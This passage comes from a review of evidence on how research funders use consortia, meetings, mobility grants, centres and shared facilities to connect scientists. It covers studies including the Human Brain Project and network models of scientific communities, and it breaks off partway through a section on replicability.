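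Still, this price is far above the €45,000 a year that the average partner institution in an FP6 network could expect. Network members need less compensation than someone who gives up a line of work, because they can keep their main projects. But €45,000 a year might fund a side project and is unlikely to change a laboratory's direction.

### Do researchers who move do worse?

Researchers may also hesitate to change topic because they expect their work to suffer. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review, assesses a large study that found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the impact of scientists' work fell as they moved further from their previous research.

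The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer was also concerned about the timing of rewards, since an early count will understate the impact of work on an unfamiliar topic if that work takes longer to attract attention. Finally, the reviewer questioned the use of journals instead of fields and suggested that changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result.

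For a funder, the main difficulty is that researchers choose when to change topics. Some change because their old line of work has stopped producing results, and their next papers might have had little impact on any subject. The penalty for someone who changes topics because of a grant could be smaller or larger. A change can also help the field even when it hurts the researcher, for instance if it adds an approach that nobody else was trying.

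Myers's results on productivity are more encouraging. In the 2018 version, he found that the costs and benefits of targeted and open research were about equal. In the published article, he concluded that more productive applicants might more than offset the extra cost of targeted grants. The two types of grant also did not clearly differ in how much they raised the standing of the journals in which winners published. These results are compatible with a pivot penalty, because most scientists who answered the calls probably did not have to change their research much.

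### Newcomers and people who would have left

In 1958, the NIH set up a review panel for genetics, then an emerging field. Azoulay and Li describe how the panel recruited distinguished scientists, defined research standards, and organised symposia that led to books on methods. Within 20 years, genetics-related applications had risen about tenfold, or 12 per cent a year. A network could have organised the symposia and written the standards, but the NIH panel also gave geneticists a permanent place to send proposals, backed by a very large budget.

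It is unclear how much of the growth the panel caused. Genetics was making rapid progress anyway, and there is no comparison with a similar field that had no panel. Some biologists may also have started calling their work genetics once a panel existed to review it.

Barriers to entry may hold newcomers back more than a lack of money does. Myers cites two studies by Pierre Azoulay and others, one of retracted papers and one of scientists who died early. In both, researchers from neighbouring fields moved in after the retractions or deaths, apparently because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. This is a reason for caution about grants that strengthen a subject's established core, since they could make the subject harder to enter.

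The best evidence that grants can keep research going comes from the former Soviet Union, where public support for science had all but disappeared. Shortly after the country broke up, a programme funded by George Soros gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists. Azoulay and Li report that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff for receiving one, and led scientists to stay in the profession. The effect was large because the alternative was often no funding. A network grant is unlikely to do as much for groups that already have secure budgets.

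Even a short gap in funding can drive some people out of a field. The Good Science Project, an American science policy group, summarises a study of staff in laboratories whose main NIH grant was renewed, in some cases after an interruption. The interruptions pushed some staff out of biomedical research and some out of work altogether. All the laboratories won their renewals, so the merit of their proposals doesn't explain the losses. A network grant that ends after five years, with nothing to follow it, can create the same kind of gap.

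Steady support can also keep a field on one approach for too long. For many years, the NIH's funding for Alzheimer's research focused on the hypothesis that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disease. According to Azoulay and Li, this came at the expense of research on inflammation, oxidative stress and another protein, tau. Drug candidates based on the amyloid hypothesis then failed repeatedly.

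### Did European research become more concentrated?

The studies so far follow individual scientists or single fields. Orsanigo and colleagues, who traced how countries became connected through the framework programmes, also examined the topics of all those projects. They used a language model to turn each of 122,570 project descriptions into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar vectors. They sorted the projects into 117 topics and merged these into 16 broad areas, from "Society", with 15,109 projects, to "Space", with 1,307.

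To measure how widely the projects ranged, they calculated a minimum spanning tree for each year. This is the shortest set of lines that connects every point, so it is longer when the projects are more spread out. They compared its length with that of a tree through the same number of random points, scattered evenly over the smallest box containing the real ones. The real tree was always shorter, and the ratio between the two lengths tended to fall over time.

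Orsanigo and colleagues concluded that European research had become increasingly concentrated on established themes. They suggested that the programmes' success at integration might be part of the reason, because shared evaluation criteria and established research hubs steer new projects towards familiar subjects.

The first of their findings doesn't support this conclusion. Real texts would always cluster more than evenly scattered points, because most combinations of ideas don't make sense. A set of newspaper articles or recipes, regardless of who funded it, would also have a shorter tree than the random points.

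The falling ratio is better evidence, but the programmes' growth could have caused it. Each side of the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among the real projects. A year with more projects will have more extreme values, which makes the box bigger and spreads out the random points. This assumes that Orsanigo and colleagues drew a new box for each year, which would explain why their random trees kept growing.

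A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the projects follow the same bell curve on every coordinate in every year, so concentration does not change. FP1 had about 800 projects a year and Horizon 2020 had about 5,000. Points scattered evenly at random over a range R have a standard deviation of R/√12, and with this many coordinates, the tree's length per point is roughly proportional to the standard deviation.

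| If concentration never changed | 800 projects a year | 5,000 projects a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected range of the real points, in standard deviations | 6.35 | 7.35 |
| Standard deviation of the random points, with the real points at 1 | 1.83 | 2.12 |
| Real tree as a share of the random tree | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The ratio falls by about 14 per cent even though the research has not changed. Crowding may add to this fall, because points get closer together as more of them fill the same space. Orsanigo and colleagues corrected for crowding by assuming that the projects varied in all 1,024 dimensions. If the descriptions varied in only about 20, the real tree would shrink by a further 9 per cent per project as the programmes grew.

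The real trees expanded mostly during the first few programmes and much less afterwards. This could mean only that the programmes had covered most of the subjects they were going to cover, not that research was narrowing. Expansion could also have slowed if applicants learned to use the same policy phrases in their proposals, because their descriptions would become more alike even if their research stayed as varied as before.

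Drawing the same number of projects from each year would remove most of the problem of growth. Testing whether the programmes were responsible would also require a comparison with rejected proposals or with European papers that had no EU funding. Orsanigo and colleagues say that such causal tests remain to be done, and acknowledge that closeness between vectors may not match intellectual closeness.

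They also found that research organisations in different countries divided their EU money among the 16 areas in more similar ways than companies did. They thought common evaluation criteria were the likely cause. But universities in most countries have much the same departments, while industries differ a lot between countries, so we would expect this pattern even without EU influence.

### Telling relabelling from real change

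Researchers are tempted to relabel their existing work because rewriting a proposal is much easier than changing what a laboratory does. Broad calls for proposals make relabelling easier. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, the US Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens". Myers notes that the call also covered a large number of other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. Many microbiologists could legitimately have applied without changing their research.

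None of this shows how common relabelling is, and in studies that rely on text it can easily look like a change of topic. When Myers ran his own abstract through the software that assigns subject headings to biomedical texts, it matched a word rather than the subject and returned "Elasticity", its heading for how materials stretch and recover. The French cluster study's keyword counts have a similar weakness.

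Myers also compared applicants' proposals with their earlier papers. The closer a call was to a researcher's past work, the closer the proposal was to that work, and the pattern was regular enough for Myers to predict how far each scientist would have to move to answer a call. But the two distances did not match one for one, as they would have if applicants had moved exactly as far as the calls required. Applicants may have had some freedom to interpret the calls, whether or not they relabelled their work.

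A funder could compare the papers researchers published before and after a grant, ignoring words that appear in the call for proposals because vocabulary is easier to fake than other changes. Researchers who have actually changed topic should cite different literature and use different methods or data. They may also have hired people with different skills or bought different equipment.

Asking what researchers stopped doing would help show whether the funding changed their work. A group that takes up a new topic without hiring anyone has less time for its old ones, so if it reports a major new direction but has dropped nothing, it has probably relabelled some of its existing work. The group's later papers would also help. If the funder's terms disappear from them within a year or two of the grant ending, and the methods stayed the same before, during and after the grant, the grant probably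 changed only the language.

Rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group for studying changes in research topics, as they are for collaboration. They will also have used the funder's language in their proposals, so any later difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the funding.

### Does it matter that the money goes to a consortium?

None of these studies isolates the effect of consortium funding on what researchers study. Myers studied ordinary NIH grants, the Soros programme supported individual scientists, and Orsanigo and colleagues pooled all types of EU project. The French cluster study comes closest, because it compared funded consortia with similar rejected ones. But the funded clusters received both money and a common organisation, so their members might have changed topics just as much if the government had paid each laboratory separately.

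The choice of partners may affect what researchers study. Gautheron (2023) studied how physicists changed their research interests and found that the effort of learning a new area influenced their moves. Physicists with more diverse collaborators changed direction more, while those with more "power" in their networks or stable institutional positions changed less. These social factors mattered most for moves between distant areas.

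If these relationships are causal, a consortium that introduces researchers to unfamiliar partners would be more likely to change what they study than one that gives established groups more influence. But the relationships may not be causal, because physicists already curious about other subjects probably look for more varied collaborators.

To separate the effect of the consortium from the effect of the money, a funder could select more groups than it needs and randomly assign them either a joint grant or individual grants of the same total value. Any later difference in topics would come from the joint arrangement. Comparing the individually funded groups with a third set that received no grant would show what the money itself had changed. Azoulay and Li recommend randomised experiments of this general kind for testing how to fund science.

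## Do meetings, mobility grants, centres or shared facilities connect researchers better?

Instead of paying for a consortium, a funder can connect a field by holding meetings, sending researchers to work elsewhere, setting up research centres or building shared facilities. Of these options, grants for stays abroad have the best evidence of changing whom researchers work with several years later. A short meeting can start collaborations cheaply, but a six-year follow-up of the best experiment found no overall increase in joint papers. Shared facilities can last a long time if governments keep paying for them, but nobody has measured whether the ties between their builders also last.

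### Ninety minutes in the same room

Researchers who meet at a workshop and later collaborate might have found each other anyway. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, dealt with this by randomly choosing who met whom. They worked with Harvard Medical School, which was offering up to $800,000 for fifteen grants on new medical uses of advanced imaging. This research needs both people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases, who usually have different training.

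Researchers first submitted a short description of a medical problem that imaging might help solve. To stay eligible, they had to attend an event on one of three consecutive evenings in early 2012. About 400 people came. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned each person to an evening they could make and to one of four rooms, which held 28 to 43 people each. After a half-hour introduction, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, and had about five weeks to apply.

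The experiment compares pairs who shared a room with pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms. Both groups had the same written information and could apply for the same money. Pairs in different rooms could still meet during a 15-minute break, so the comparison may slightly understate the effect of talking.

Pairs who shared a room were about 75 per cent more likely to apply together than other pairs (0.28 per cent compared with 0.16 per cent). The rates are low because a room of 35 people contains 595 possible pairs, and most people had other partners in mind. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one attendee. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together. About 11 would have done so at the other pairs' rate, so the sessions added only about eight.

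With so few pairs, the effect's size is very uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent. Even this seems too narrow, because their main estimate is 0.12 percentage points with a standard error of 0.07, which implies an interval from about −10 to +160 per cent. The result suggests that conversation helps people find partners, but it would be unwise to plan a programme around the 75 per cent figure.

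The effect also seems to come entirely from people in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The numbers of pairs below are calculated from the shares Boudreau and colleagues report.

| Pairs applying together | Shared a room | In different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

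Boudreau and colleagues write that the rate of applying together rose from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent for pairs in the same area. The counts give a new rate of 1.3 per cent, so 0.94 seems to be the size of the increase. People from different areas were no more likely to apply together if they had shared a room. This is discouraging for a funder that wants to join separate fields, since putting their members in a room might mostly create ties within each field.

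Differences in method may be easier to overcome. Pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician applied together 0.27 per cent of the time if they had shared a room and 0.16 per cent if they had not, which is close to the result for all pairs. Perhaps people with different skills can work together easily if they care about the same disease. But the 0.27 per cent figure is based on only nine pairs.

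### Six years later

An application does not necessarily lead to a lasting collaboration. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed up the same experiment by counting joint papers from 2013 to 2018 for the 306 participants whose electronic badges had worked properly at the event. The badges recorded which people stood face to face for at least a minute.

On average, sharing a room made no detectable difference to joint papers. The best estimate was a decrease of 0.007 papers per pair, with a margin of error from −0.035 to +0.021. Pairs averaged only 0.031 joint papers over the six years, so the top of that range would be an increase of about two-thirds. The experiment was too small to rule out a lasting effect that a funder would care about.

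Lane and colleagues put more weight on how the results differed between types of pair. They estimated that talking led to 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs in the same area, who also cited each other less. They interpret this to mean that people need something in common to work together, but people in the same field may come to see each other as competitors. This would mean the pairs most likely to apply together after meeting were not the ones who gained most in the long run.

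Neither estimate is reliable. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs, about 300, had partly overlapping areas, and roughly 80 of those had shared a room. The margin of error for their gain runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers. The model also predicts that pairs in the same area who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible, so the sizes it estimates can't be taken literally.

The evidence that people learned from each other is slightly better. Lane and colleagues counted the subject keywords on each scientist's later papers that had previously appeared only on the other person's. Among pairs whose earlier work had moderately overlapping keywords, talking raised the share of keywords picked up from the other person's papers from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent, or by about six keywords per scientist. A meeting might therefore influence what people study even if they never publish together. However,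 this was one of many comparisons, and it only narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Sending researchers abroad

A stay at another institution gives researchers years to get to know new partners. The Swiss National Science Foundation pays for researchers with a few years' experience after their doctorate to work abroad for up to three years. *Money to move* (Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, 2020) studied 1,132 people who applied between 2003 and 2011. On average, they asked for about CHF 117,000 for a stay of 25 months.

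Reviewers gave each application one of seven grades. The chance of winning a grant jumped from about 11 per cent just below the usual cutoff to 78 per cent just above it. Baruffaldi and colleagues compared applicants on either side, after allowing for the general tendency of applicants with better grades to do better later. Because the cutoff was not strict, they then scaled up the difference:

effect of the grant = jump in the outcome at the cutoff / jump in the chance of winning

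The chance of winning a grant jumped by about 67 percentage points at the cutoff. If an outcome jumped by 13 points there, the estimated effect of the grant would be 13/0.67, or about 19 points.

Winners of mobility grants were 47 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful applicants to be abroad in the first year. Many unsuccessful applicants found other funding to go abroad, so about half of the grants paid for moves that would have happened anyway. After five years, winners were still 24 percentage points more likely to be abroad, but the difference was close to zero by the seventh year.

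Baruffaldi and colleagues measured new ties by listing everyone an applicant had published with up to five years after the grant began, then calculating the share who first became co-authors after it began. This share was 20 percentage points higher for winners, which is a large effect. For example, a hypothetical researcher with 27 earlier co-authors, about the average, who gained 27 new ones without a grant would have a share of 50 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would require 63 new ones.

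Winners did not publish more papers, so the extra co-authors may partly reflect longer author lists. But both the winners and their new co-authors published in more highly cited journals. The gain in journal quality remained, though it was less certain, when Baruffaldi and colleagues excluded all papers with an address in the host institution's city. The benefits therefore don't seem to come only from co-authoring a prestigious laboratory's papers.

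The grants did less to change what researchers studied. The share of winners' references that went to their own earlier papers fell by 2 percentage points, a large drop against an average of 3 per cent. Baruffaldi and colleagues took this as a sign that winners were exploring new topics. It could also be because winners had more co-authors, which leaves each author's earlier work with a smaller share of the references. Winners published in about 1.5 new fields in five years, compared with 1.6 for unsuccessful applicants, so they appear to have stayed within their specialisms. Like the Harvard sessions, the grants seem to have connected people who already had a lot in common.

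Winning a mobility grant raised the share of new co-authors by 35 percentage points among applicants who had not had one before, but had a negligible effect on the others. This suggests that moving mattered more than the money, which mostly covered a salary. It also means that a funder would probably gain little from sending the same people abroad twice.

The main weakness is that the comparison is coarse, with only seven grades and only about four applicants near the cutoff in each round. Applicants just above the cutoff were also less likely to have had an earlier mobility grant, apparently because the foundation favoured newcomers. Baruffaldi and colleagues counted new co-authors but did not follow each partnership. The five-year period includes up to three years of funding, so some new partners may have written one paper with the visitor and never worked with them again.

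### Centres for tobacco research

A research centre can keep people in contact for longer and pay them to work on a common subject. In 1999, the US National Cancer Institute began funding a group of tobacco research centres because it thought researchers in different disciplines were working in isolation and breakthroughs were becoming rarer. Each centre had to run at least three research projects, train researchers, fund pilot studies, provide shared technical and statistical services, and collaborate with the other centres.

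*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared six of the centres with ordinary NIH grants to individual tobacco researchers. The centres ran 39 projects between 1999 and 2009, most of them lasting five years. One comparison group had 39 grants of similar length, and the other had 21 ten-year grants.

| | Centres | Ten-year grants | Mostly five-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
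| Number of projects | 39 | 21 | 39 |
| Papers in the second year | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Total papers after ten years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Average co-authors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Projects with no papers | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The centres published slowly at first but had overtaken both groups by the fifth year. They ran nearly twice as many projects as the ten-year grants and also published papers from their pilot studies and shared services, so comparing the two totals is unfair. Per project, the centres published about as many papers as the ten-year grants, in journals of similar standing.

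Even the figures per project depend heavily on one investigator, who held two exceptionally productive ten-year grants. Without these, the average for the ten-year grants falls from 1.70 papers a year to 1.09. The centres' clearest advantage was consistency, since only one of their projects produced nothing, compared with a quarter of the shorter grants. Hall and colleagues suggested that regular meetings, site visits and a midterm review kept projects on track. The ten-year grants were just as consistent, so stable funding might be part of the explanation.

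Longer author lists are weak evidence that the centres connected separate groups, because the additional authors could have been junior members of the same laboratories rather than researchers from other disciplines. Hall and colleagues did not report the co-authors' disciplines or whether they had worked together before. The data stop when the funding does, so they don't show whether the collaborations continued. Most of the evaluators worked for the institute that had funded the centres.

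Other research on centres and teams doesn't settle the question. *University research centers and the composition of research collaborations* (2008) compared scientists inside and outside university centres and found that only some features of the centres were associated with the expected patterns of collaboration. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* reports that members of funded clinical teams published more almost as soon as the teams formed. This rise probably came partly from work already under way, because new clinical research takes time to publish.

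### The cost of working across universities

Hall and colleagues attributed the centres' slow start partly to the time and effort it takes partners to divide up work, share information and settle disagreements. Both tend to increase when partners are in different places. Cummings (2010) lists less informal conversation, more delays and more misunderstandings among the effects of distance, and adds that universities may differ in their teaching schedules, promotion rules and authorship customs.

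*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge between investigators did better at producing new knowledge, creating tools and training students. Projects involving more universities coordinated less in these ways and had fewer such results. A statistical analysis suggested that they had fewer results because they coordinated less.

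This result does not prove that adding a university harms a project, because researchers may bring in more universities when a problem is especially difficult, and a team struggling for other reasons may also coordinate badly. The result still matters for large consortia, since the average FP6 network had about thirty institutions to coordinate.

An earlier study by the same researchers suggests that distance between institutions may be harder to manage than differences between disciplines. According to the summary in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, the study covered 62 projects that began with grants in 1998 and 1999. Projects with leaders from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects with leaders from more universities reported fewer. Bringing distant partners together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

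At Harvard, by contrast, a difference in specialism seemed to matter a lot. One explanation is that people in the Harvard experiment were still choosing partners, while the 62 projects had already formed and won funding. Researchers may rarely choose a partner from another specialism, but those who do may have unusually good reasons and work well together. If so, a funder that pushes unwilling groups into interdisciplinary projects should expect worse results than the 62 projects had.

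Cummings and Kiesler later examined 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that those who had already done a project together had stronger working ties. Distance and differences in discipline also did less harm to these pairs. As with the EU networks that Defazio and colleagues followed, the partners may have learned to work together, or the pairs that suited each other may have continued. Either way, a funder could pay for a small joint project before committing to a large grant.

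### The Human Brain Project

Shared facilities can connect groups that don't write papers together or agree on a research plan. The most expensive recent European example, the Human Brain Project, began with a specific plan to build a computer simulation of the human brain, for which the European Commission awarded the neuroscientist Henry Markram $1.3 billion in 2013 (Theil, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, 2015). The final cost was lower, at €607 million over ten years for 155 institutions in 19 countries, including the partners' own contributions (Human Brain Project, *Spotlights on major achievements*, 2023).

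That is about €390,000 a year per institution, roughly eight times what the average partner in an FP6 network received. According to Ebell (2016), the first phase cost €54 million over two and a half years and produced prototypes of six computing platforms for research. The project was supposed to unite the field and had enough money for a lot of joint research, but it quickly divided the field instead.

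The dispute was largely about who decided what to study. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that a three-person executive committee had cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study how the brain produces thought and behaviour. In July 2014, critics published an open letter attacking the project's science and organisation. More than 800 scientists signed it and threatened a boycott.

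The project's board called in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, whose committee reported in March 2015. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the committee largely agreed with the critics, faulted the concentration of power in a few scientists, particularly Markram, and told the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals. Two of the 27 committee members dissented, according to a version of Theil's article reposted by AMICOR (2015).

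The board had already voted to disband the executive committee. A presentation to the project's funders, published by FLAG-ERA (2015), lists the steps that followed, including less concentrated power and more cognitive neuroscience. It also notes that a Commission review had rated the project good after its first year. As with the Networks of Excellence, a favourable review during the grant did not reliably show whether the field was integrating.

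Both programmes failed at deciding jointly what to study. Partners in the Networks of Excellence would not let a committee direct their research, while in the Human Brain Project a small committee did so without the support of much of the field. Joint planning may integrate a field only if the people whose work it affects have a say in the plan.

### What remained of the project

The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, as Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* notes. By then its aims had changed. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* puts EBRAINS first among the goals of the last phase. EBRAINS is an online facility that gives researchers access to brain atlases, data and simulation tools.

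The final assessment was very favourable. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the project with "a new interdisciplinary culture of collaboration". Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024), based on a Jülich press release, says the independent panel also found a lasting impact on brain research and praised EBRAINS as a facility that continues to advance it. These expert judgements don't show whether the 155 institutions work together more than similar institutions outside the project.

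EBRAINS has continued beyond the end of the project, with more EU money. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers a follow-on project, EBRAINS 2.0, which began in January 2024, three months after the old funding ended. Like HiPEAC, EBRAINS has therefore not yet had to operate without EU funding.

Records of who uses EBRAINS would be better evidence of integration than its survival. If many users come from laboratories outside the original project, including those of its former critics, the facility has probably connected parts of the field that the simulation plan divided. If most users are its own developers, it may be little more than the old consortium under a new name. An evaluator could also check whether users combine data from several laboratories, since many people can use the same website without using each other's results.

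### Comparing the designs

These results are hard to rank because the studies measured different things. A joint application takes much less commitment than a joint paper, and a new co-author might be a long-term partner or one of twenty authors on a paper. Cost is easier to compare in some cases. At roughly 1.5 Swiss francs to the euro, the €7 million that an average FP6 network received would have paid for about 90 Swiss mobility grants. By the Swiss estimate, about 42 of the recipients would not otherwise have been abroad in the first year.

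Mobility grants therefore look better than a large, thinly funded network for a funder that mainly wants new personal ties. They would do less for shared data or joint planning. The evidence doesn't show that either mobility grants or the Harvard sessions connect people from different fields. The French clusters, discussed below, are an example of a consortium grant with a good comparison group.

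| Design | Cost, where known | Strength of evidence | Known lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard sessions | Cost of the events unknown; grants of $50,000 each | Random assignment, but only 52 joint applications | No detectable increase in joint papers over six years |
| Swiss mobility grants | About CHF 117,000 requested per person | Fairly strong: applicants on either side of a cutoff | Share of new co-authors 20 points higher over five years; survival of each tie unknown |
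| US tobacco centres | Unknown | Moderate: similar grants, but no random assignment | Unknown, because the data stop with the funding |
| Projects across several universities | Unknown | Weak on causes: funded projects compared with each other | Unknown, though previous partners had stronger working ties |
| Human Brain Project and EBRAINS | €607 million over ten years | Weak: expert judgement without a comparison group | EBRAINS continues on a new EU grant; effect on ties unknown |
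| French clusters | €8.8 million each over eight years | Fairly strong: rejected clusters with similar grades | Unknown after the grants; 30% more collaboration in their last years |

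## Is a more connected field a better one?

Funders of research networks usually assume that a connected field makes better progress than a fragmented one. Connection spreads results faster and makes larger experiments possible. But models and laboratory experiments suggest that a group can settle on one approach too early when all its members see each other's results. This risk is greatest when the problem is hard and evidence is scarce. In biomedical research, findings also seem less reliable when the same few people write most of the papers about them.

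### The case for connection

Groups that don't know each other's plans duplicate work. Suppose ten groups each pick one of ten equally promising leads at random. On average, they will cover 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 leads. If they divided the leads between them, they would cover all ten. The duplication has some value, though, because a lead that two groups pursue gets an independent check.

Connected groups also hear about results sooner. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a philosopher's survey of research on how beliefs spread, notes that new information travels fastest when everyone is in touch with everyone else. Mistakes also travel fastest in such a network.

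Shared standards let groups compare and pool their data. If ten laboratories with 100 patients each combine their results, the margin of error shrinks to less than a third of what each would have alone. Some effects are too small to detect without pooled data.

A funder has to weigh these benefits against the time and money it takes to coordinate many institutions. Another objection is that connection can lead a field to the wrong answer, even if coordination takes no time or money.

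### Zollman's model

In an earlier paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagined four medical researchers who can work on an old treatment or a new one. They understand the old treatment well, so further work on it teaches them nothing about which is better. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better. Researchers A, B, C and D initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only C and D test it.

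The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D both get mildly unfavourable results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (0.4 / 0.6) for each unfavourable result they know about

D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Two unfavourable results reduce these to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. D now prefers the old treatment, and so does everyone else, so nobody will test the new one again and discover the mistake. The chance of two unfavourable results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

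If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and D would have run another test. We can extend the example by seating the researchers in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, so that each sees only the results of their two neighbours.

| Probability that the new treatment is better | At the start | After everyone shares | After sharing in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
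| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D keeps going and has a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result next time. Across all possible results, the fully connected group has about a 25 per cent chance of abandoning the better treatment within two rounds, compared with about 7 per cent for the ring. But this depends on who is next to whom in the ring. If C and D were neighbours, two unfavourable results in the first round would end the research in the ring as well.

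Zollman simulated larger groups, running each network 10,000 times. Rings found the better method more often than fully connected groups but took longer. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. Disappointing results led about four times as many researchers to switch methods in the fully connected six-person network as in the most reliable one.

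These results apply only when the new method is better. If the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and more connected networks do so faster. In the model, nobody returns to a method once everyone has dropped it, whereas researchers in real fields sometimes revive old ideas.

### How hard does the problem have to be?

For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the model under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50 per cent and the new one 50.1 per cent, with each researcher making 1,000 trials a round. The difference is so small that about 46 per cent of 1,000-trial batches of the new method would make it look worse than the old one, and an ordinary clinical study comparing two groups of patients would need nearly eight million people in all to detect it reliably.

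Rosenstock and colleagues found that, in groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time. It disappeared at 52.5 per cent, where only about one batch in 20 would be misleading. The advantage was larger when researchers collected less data per round and smaller when there were more researchers.

With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method 99.12 per cent of the time, and the ring always found it. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the fully connected group would take 20 months and the ring about 165 years.

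Rosenstock and colleagues therefore doubted that the effect often occurs in real science, though they did not rule it out. Few fields have to choose between methods this similar, but small fields with noisy evidence are common. They also pointed to variants of the model in which connection helps. In one, researchers regularly try methods they think are worse, and in another, participants simply try to persuade the community of their own view.

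They argued that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. A community could instead require more evidence before dropping a method, or keep some researchers working on an unpopular one. In the four-person example, C and D can share their results with everyone without harm, as long as someone keeps testing the new treatment.

This remedy suits funders because individual researchers have little reason to adopt it. As Zollman explains in his survey, someone who explores an option that looks inferior is worse off for it, while the whole group benefits. A funder can pay for that exploration directly, without keeping the groups apart.

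### Searching for combinations

Many research problems offer far more than two options. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated people searching a large set of possible solutions. Each person copied a neighbour's solution if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change to their own. On a complex problem, well-connected groups improved faster at first but tended to converge on a solution that was merely good. Poorly connected groups did better in the long run because they had explored more possibilities.

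In an experiment with 16-person networks, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015, *Facts and Figuring*) found that people in tightly clustered networks gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. A funder might therefore want groups to share data widely but work on explanations separately.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether partial isolation helps people build on each other's discoveries. In groups of six, 144 students at the University of Montpellier played a computer game. Each player had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which led to better remedies along one of two paths. To get past the third discovery on either path, a group needed the third discovery from both.

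In 12 of the groups, all players saw each other's remedies after each attempt. Each of the other 12 groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts.

| Share of groups that made each discovery | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third discovery on path A | 50% | 92% |
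| Third discovery on path B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The gap in the last row, 7 of 12 groups compared with none, would arise by chance in only about one in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they reached their best remedy after an average of 35 attempts and then stopped improving. Their chosen path already gave them higher scores, which discouraged them from starting again on the other. Every partly connected group that made both discoveries combined them.

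Isolating pairs from each other did not guarantee that they would take different paths. In three of the partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same one. If pairs choose between two paths at random, this should happen a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. With five pairs, it would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. A funder could avoid this by assigning different approaches to different groups.

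Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress depended on combining two separate lines of work, which favours groups that keep both alive. They discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which better-connected groups did better. In that task, people searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere on it at any time, so a group that got stuck could easily start again. A research group that has spent years on equipment and training for one approach is more like Derex and Boyd's players. But copying was effortless in their game, whereas small isolated groups in the real world may lose skills or fail to learn them. Derex and Boyd therefore expected an intermediate level of connection to work best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd later reached the same conclusion with a simulation in *Divide and conquer* (2018).

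### Do centralised communities produce less reliable findings?

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) looked for such effects in real science. They checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene against a large set of experiments, which robots carried out independently of earlier results. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

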